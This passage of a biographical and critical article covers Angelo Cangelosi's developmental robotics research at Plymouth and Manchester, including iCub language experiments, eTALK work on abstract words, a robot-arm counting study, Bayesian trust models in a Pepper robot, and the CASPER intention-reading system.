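Plymouth set up its Centre for Robotics and Neural Systems in 2010 by merging two centres, one for theoretical and computational neuroscience and one for interactive intelligent systems. Cangelosi was the director, and Tony Belpaeme and Thomas Wennekers helped him lead the work in robotics and computational neuroscience respectively. By the 2014 assessment, the centre had 15 staff. Plymouth University reported that new grants in computer science had risen from £2 million in the previous assessment period to more than £13.5 million. The ITALK grant had paid for the €200,000 iCub, and in 2012 the centre added touch-sensitive skin to the robot's hands and forearms.

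Besides ITALK, Cangelosi took part in several EU projects during these years, some of which other institutions ran. The list below draws on the 2014 submission and on the University of Plymouth's page about the centre:

| Project | Subject | Role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ROBOTDOC (2009–2014) | Doctoral training in developmental robotics for 17 fellows | Cangelosi's centre coordinated it |
| APRIL (awarded 2015) | Industrial doctorates in personal robotics, with Aldebaran Robotics | Cangelosi led it with Belpaeme and a colleague named Dahl |
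| POETICON++ | Language for robots | Partner |
| ROBOT-ERA | Robot companions for older people | Partner; Paolo Dario in Pisa coordinated it |
| DCOMM (awarded 2015) | Deictic communication, such as pointing | Cangelosi led Plymouth's part |
| MoveCare | Robots and games to help older people live independently | Cangelosi led Plymouth's part; Milan coordinated it |

Belpaeme coordinated two of the centre's best-known projects, ALIZ-E on robots for children in hospital and L2TOR on robots that teach a second language. Cangelosi also led British-funded projects, including the £1.6 million BABEL, which involved the University of Manchester. The centre planned to connect Manchester's brain-inspired SpiNNaker chips to the iCub.

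### The 2015 book and ITALK's hypothesis

In 2015, Cangelosi and Matthew Schlesinger, a psychologist at Southern Illinois University, published *Developmental Robotics: From Babies to Robots*, which they presented as the first comprehensive overview of the field. Its chapters cover curiosity, movement, perception, social learning, language and abstract knowledge. Each begins with findings from child psychology and then describes corresponding robot experiments. *From Babies to Robots* (Cangelosi and Schlesinger, 2018), a later article for psychologists, uses a case study of a baby robot to argue that such experiments can help explain how children learn their first words.

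Plymouth's press release for the book, *New book reveals the link between robot and child development* (2015), went much further, claiming that the university's iCub had developed the language abilities of a two- to three-year-old because it had progressed from naming objects to forming short sentences. Stefik and Price judged in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2024) that such systems had not surpassed children younger than toddlers. The press release seems to confuse reaching a milestone with having a child's abilities. A robot that combines a few adjectives, nouns and verbs in a laboratory produces the kind of sentence a two-year-old does, but a two-year-old can also talk about meals, pets and missing toys without a researcher preparing the scene.

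Linda Smith, who worked on the posture experiment, wrote the book's foreword. She argued that scientists usually break things into simple parts, and that this has not explained how the parts combine into an agent that can act by itself. Stefik and Price quote her when making a similar point, that babies develop many abilities at once while researchers tend to study them one at a time.

This is a serious problem for ITALK's hypothesis, which is about how abilities affect one another's development. A model of one ability can't test it, and even an iCub that learns several things may contain a separate system for each. A proper test would train otherwise identical robots under different conditions. Some could never practise handling objects, and others could have a tutor who ignored what they did. If the hypothesis is right, these robots should learn language more slowly than robots that had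 both practice with objects and a responsive tutor. ITALK showed that researchers could build action, social interaction and simple language into one robot, but without such a comparison it didn't show that the robot needed action and social interaction to learn language.

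## Manchester since 2018: abstract words, trust and present roles

Cangelosi moved to the University of Manchester in 2018, probably in the summer. His Manchester profile gives no starting date but lists him as a visiting professor at Plymouth from 1 August 2018, which suggests he had just left his post there. Since then he has worked mainly on trust between people and robots and on abstract words, which do not refer to objects one can point to.

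He leads the Cognitive Robotics Lab in the Department of Computer Science. The lab has a "Robot Home" for experiments in which people interact with robots, and its machines include three humanoids (an iCub, a Pepper and a Nao) and two robot arms. Its website lists eight postdoctoral researchers and 11 doctoral students.

The Manchester Centre for Robotics and AI now has more than 100 researchers and doctoral students, according to the University of Manchester's *Centre for Robotics and AI*. The university's *Manchester launches centre to design AI-enhanced robots for real world applications* (2022) announced the centre on 8 April 2022, after a first workshop with more than 90 participants. Its members work on robots for places such as nuclear sites and hospitals, on verifying that autonomous systems behave as intended, and on ethics. Cangelosi's profile, which lists a prize from September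 2026, describes him as the centre's founder and co-director.

### eTALK and the problem of abstract words

On 30 March 2023, the University of Manchester's *Manchester experts to help robots better understand human emotions and improve dialogue* (2023) announced that the European Research Council (ERC) had awarded Cangelosi €2.5 million for a project called eTALK. The ERC selected the project for an Advanced Grant, but UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's national research funder, is providing the money. Cangelosi's profile lists him as the leader of a five-year project, probably eTALK, that began on 26 June 2024.

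In the posture experiment at Plymouth, the iCub could learn "modi" because there was a ball to look at. It could not have learned "happiness", "many", or the "likes" in "Mary likes John" that way. A learner might instead get the meaning of "happiness" from a description, through symbolic theft, though most of the words in the description would be abstract too.

The eTALK team plans to study how children and adults learn and use abstract words, and to build robots that learn them in similar ways. It will then test the robots as tutors that help children with numbers and other abstract concepts, and as companions that talk with older people and help them in everyday life.

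In the announcement, Cangelosi said that 72% of the words we use are abstract, "but today's robots can only understand the concrete words". His examples of abstract words include "some", "many" and words for feelings. The announcement gives no source for the 72% figure, which depends heavily on what counts as abstract. According to the announcement, smart machines understand only about a third of the meaning of human language. This looks like the remaining 28% rounded up, which would assume that every word carries an equal share of the meaning.

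The statement about robots, taken literally, was already too strong in March 2023. *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents* (Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes two systems of that period, SayCan and PaLM-E, that used large language models to turn an instruction into steps for a robot. Such models use abstract words fluently, and a robot connected to one can respond to those words. In September 2025, Google DeepMind demonstrated a robot that looked up local recycling rules online and sorted objects into the right bins.

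Cangelosi's statement is easier to defend if "understand" means that the robot has connected the word with its own experience. A language model learns "happiness" largely from other words, much like the reader with only a Hungarian dictionary. But a robot can follow many instructions without grounding words in experience.

Baraldi, Cangelosi and colleagues also tested three robot-control systems in simulation. Some of the instructions used positional words such as "right of" and "beside", which name no object either. Two of the systems, Octo and RT-1-X, turn images and an instruction into arm movements, and neither has a large language model at its core. The third, RoboGen, uses a large language model to divide a task into steps and to write the scoring rules by which the robot learns them.

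| System | Instructions | Moved the right object | Object reached its target | Grasped it properly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Octo | Examples | 47.9% | 16.0% | 46.5% |
| Octo | New | 16% | 0% | 9.3% |
| RT-1-X | Examples | 16.5% | 1.7% | 9.1% |
| RT-1-X | New | 29.3% | 4% | 14.7% |
| RoboGen | Examples | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| RoboGen | New | 100% | 71% | 14% |

Octo and RT-1-X each had 75 attempts at new instructions. Octo never put the object in the right place, and RT-1-X apparently did so three times, always when told to put a cube to the right of a plate. But both systems also did badly at simply putting one thing on another, so positional words can't be the only problem. RoboGen got the object to its target in five of its seven new tasks but grasped it properly in only one, because its simulated gripper had started to work like a suction cup. RoboGen, the system with the language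 model, was therefore better at following the words than at handling the objects, roughly the opposite of what one would expect from the 2023 statement. However, seven tasks in a different simulator are weak evidence, and all three systems date from 2023 or 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to the best robots of 2026.

### A robot arm that learns to count

Numbers are probably the easiest abstract words to teach a robot, because a count has a right answer and the objects are in view. In *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot*, Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi (2026) report an eTALK experiment in which a robot arm visited up to ten balls in turn while a wrist camera took a picture at each step.

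Shangguan and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, on the pictures and the angles of two of the arm's joints. It learned two tasks together: predicting the joint angles at every step and giving the number of balls at the end. For comparison, they also trained networks on the pictures alone.

With a tenth of the training data, the network with joint angles counted correctly 96.8% of the time, compared with 60.6% for a network with pictures only. Both had previously learned to recognise objects in ordinary photographs, which helped the first network and hurt the second. Without this pretraining, the best picture-only network scored 77.9% and the network with joint angles 90.1%, so joint angles still helped, but less than the first comparison suggests. With all the data, the best scores for the two types of network were 100%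 and 97.6%.

Shangguan and colleagues then shuffled the joint angles among the training examples, so that the angles no longer matched the pictures. The network became worse at predicting the angles but still counted correctly 96.6% of the time. They concluded that the arm's movements gave the network no useful information about the number of balls. They think the extra task of predicting movement helped by constraining what the network could learn, and they call this "minimalist embodiment".

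This result is a problem for embodiment, because if signals from the wrong movements work as well as signals from the right ones, it is unclear why they have to come from a body. Shangguan and colleagues did not test whether an extra prediction task unrelated to movement would work as well.

A simpler explanation may be that the recurrent network learned to count steps, since the arm took more steps when there were more balls. It could have done this with correct or shuffled angles. The picture-only networks could not keep track of steps, because they either used a single picture or averaged the pictures together. The obvious check would have been a recurrent network trained on pictures alone, but none of the 16 versions in the paper's main table is one.

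Young children learn what "one" means, then "two", then "three", and only later grasp that counting works for any number. The network with joint angles also mastered the numbers in order, even when each round of training presented them from ten down to one. The picture-only networks became roughly right about all the numbers at once. Shangguan and colleagues acknowledge that their data contained more examples of small numbers, which could partly explain these results.

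### Trust in both directions

Cangelosi has studied how people decide when to rely on a robot, and how a robot can decide when to rely on people, who may be careless or dishonest. Both lines of work draw on theory of mind, the ability to attribute to others beliefs and intentions that may differ from one's own.

Cangelosi co-authored *Shall I Trust You?* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2020), a study of preschool and school-age children who played a game with either a person or a humanoid robot. The researchers generally found no substantial difference in how the children gained, lost and regained trust in the person and the robot. A game has low stakes, so this doesn't show that people would trust a robot as readily as a person with their health or safety.

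*Would a robot trust you?* (Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues, 2019) presents the early model of a robot's trust in people. It builds on a mathematical model that Patacchiola and Cangelosi published in 2016, and adapts an experiment with 90 children aged three to five. Each child watched an adult give advice about which of two boxes held a sticker. The adult was either a "helper", who always pointed to the correct box, or a "tricker", who always pointed to the wrong one. The same adult then advised the child, and only the five-year-olds treated helpers and trickers differently.

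Vinanzi and colleagues put a Pepper robot in the child's place, across a table from a person who hid a sticker at one of two positions. For the first six rounds with each person, the robot looked wherever the person suggested and recorded whether the sticker was there. From these records it built a Bayesian network, which used probabilities to link what the person believed, what the person suggested, what the robot believed and where the robot should look. The robot recognised people by their faces and kept a separate network for each.

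The researchers gave the robot one of two versions of theory of mind. When a suggestion turned out to be wrong, the "mature" version recorded that the person had believed the opposite of what they said, while the "immature" version recorded that they had believed what they said. When a helper pointed to a position, both versions assigned a probability of 0.65 to looking there. When a tricker pointed to a position, the mature version assigned 0.65 to the other one, while the immature version followed the tricker's suggestion.

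This matches the difference between older and younger children, but the researchers had programmed that difference, and the robot did not develop from one stage to the other. The experiment also did not test whether the model can tell deception from honest mistakes, as it is supposed to, because every person in it either always helped or always tricked. A robot could have passed by tallying how often each person was right.

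The more original part of the model deals with strangers. When the robot met someone new, it built a network for them out of memories of other people. It first scored each memory for importance:

importance = |information in the event − average information in events with that person| ÷ (time since the event + 1)

"Information" has its technical sense here, in which less likely events carry more of it. A lie from someone who had always been truthful would therefore score highly at first, then lower as time passed. The robot discarded memories that scored 0.005 or less, kept one copy of those up to 0.3, two of those up to 0.6 and three of the rest. It then drew five memories from this collection and added a mirror image of each, with the sticker at the other position, to make a history of ten events.

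In simulations, Vinanzi and colleagues let the robot meet eight people, ranging from all helpers to all trickers, and then generated 100 networks for a stranger. The robot tended to trust the stranger if it had met mostly helpers, but not if it had met mostly trickers. They compared this to the psychologist Erik Erikson's idea that infants learn to trust or mistrust the world from the care they receive. The result follows almost directly from building the stranger's record out of other people's behaviour. They described their aim as a "firm but changeable prejudice", but in practice this could lead a care home robot to doubt a new resident because earlier ones had misled it.

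Cangelosi continued this research with later grants. In about 2021, Loughborough University listed him as principal investigator for the Trust Node of UKRI's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, and for THRIVE++, a project with the US Air Force's research laboratory on trust and theory of mind.

A robot has to know what someone is trying to do before it can judge whether they will do their part of a job. In *CASPER*, Vinanzi and Cangelosi (2022) presented a system for recognising a person's goal. They tested it in a simulated kitchen with a robot, seven objects and a simulated person who was making breakfast, having a drink or preparing lunch.

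CASPER replaces exact coordinates with rough descriptions such as "near" or "moving towards". It uses these to identify movements such as picking something up, combines the movements into actions such as cooking, and compares the actions with stored plans for the three goals. If the person moves the biscuits to the plate and starts eating, the goal must be breakfast. A separate component rejects impossible interpretations, such as somebody cooking the biscuits.

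In the journal version, Vinanzi and Cangelosi (2024) ran five trials for each goal and varied where the person started and how fast they moved. The robot identified the goal correctly in all 15 trials, after 42 seconds on average for breakfast and 82 seconds for lunch. It then planned to wait for the person to finish eating, then wash up. Without the component that rejected impossible interpretations, it was just as accurate but slower.

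A perfect score is less remarkable when there are only three possible goals and the simulated person follows the same plans the robot has stored. Real people forget steps or change their minds. Vinanzi and Cangelosi acknowledge that someone has to write every plan by hand, but argue that in return the system can explain each step of its reasoning. CASPER doesn't yet estimate trust. Vinanzi and colleagues proposed combining trust with intention reading in 2019, and in 2024 it was still a planned addition.

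### Safety and public statements

An October 2025 paper by Baraldi and colleagues, most of whom work at a Huawei laboratory, is mainly a review of world models. These AI systems take what a robot or car currently senses, together with an instruction or other condition, and predict what will happen next or what the machine should do. The team looked for mistakes that could make a machine dangerous, which they call "pathologies".

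Six of the systems that Baraldi and colleagues tested generate video of possible futures. In one video, a car suddenly appeared from behind a truck, and in another, traffic lights floated in the air. On a scale where 4 means realistic, the six systems averaged between 2.3 and 2.7. Other AI models gave these scores, though the researchers consider human judges more reliable. Among the systems that control robots, RoboGen broke physical constraints, for example by colliding with things, in 45.5% of its tasks, compared with about 5% for Octo and RT-1-X. The researchers suggest using formal logic to block unsafe commands and training robots with scoring rules that account for fragile objects.

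The trust research is relevant here because people react to what a robot does. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that avoiding obstacles is therefore not enough for safety, and that a robot's predictions need to include theory of mind.

Cangelosi does not appear to have taken a public position on AI regulation or on whether advanced AI could threaten humanity. His closest public statements are about trustworthy robots. Manchester Lit & Phil's *Cognitive Robotics* (2024), the programme for his public talk on 29 October 2024, announced a discussion of the ethics of trustworthy AI and the limits of large language models. It also gave one of his main conclusions, that people and robots collaborate better when each can understand the other's intentions and the robot can explain its decisions. On 30 June 2026, Robohub's *Developmental Robotics for Language Grounding* (2026)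 listed an invited lecture by Cangelosi, again on language.

### Editorial posts, fellowships and visiting posts

Most of the dates below come from Cangelosi's Manchester profile, parts of which are out of date. Its opening paragraph still describes him as a Turing Fellow, but a list further down gives December 2024 as the end of that fellowship.

| Role | Dates |
| --- | --- |
| Editor-in-chief, *IEEE Transactions on Autonomous Mental Development* | 2015 |
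| Editor-in-chief, *Interaction Studies* | Current; start date not given |
| Editor-in-chief, *IET Cognitive Computation and Systems* | Current; start date not given |
| Chair, ICDL conference on development and learning, Beijing | 2021 |
| Chair, ICANN conference on neural networks, Bristol | 2022 |
| Fellow, Alan Turing Institute, London | 1 October 2018 to 31 December 2024 |
| Visiting professor, University of Plymouth | 1 August 2018 to 31 July 2020 |
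| Visiting distinguished research fellow, AIST, Tokyo | 2018 to 2022 |
| Visiting professor, Università Cattolica, Milan | Since 2019 |
| Visiting fellow, Loughborough University | 2021–22 |
| Visiting professor, Hohai University, China | Current; start date not given |
| Fellow, British Computer Society | Date not given |
| Senior member, IEEE | Date not given |

In 2022 he and the Japanese roboticist Minoru Asada published *Cognitive Robotics*, an edited book on the wider field of applying ideas from cognitive science and biology to robots. The profile lists more than 300 publications and over £38 million in grants as coordinator or principal investigator. Manchester Lit & Phil gave the same figures in 2024, so the current totals are probably higher.
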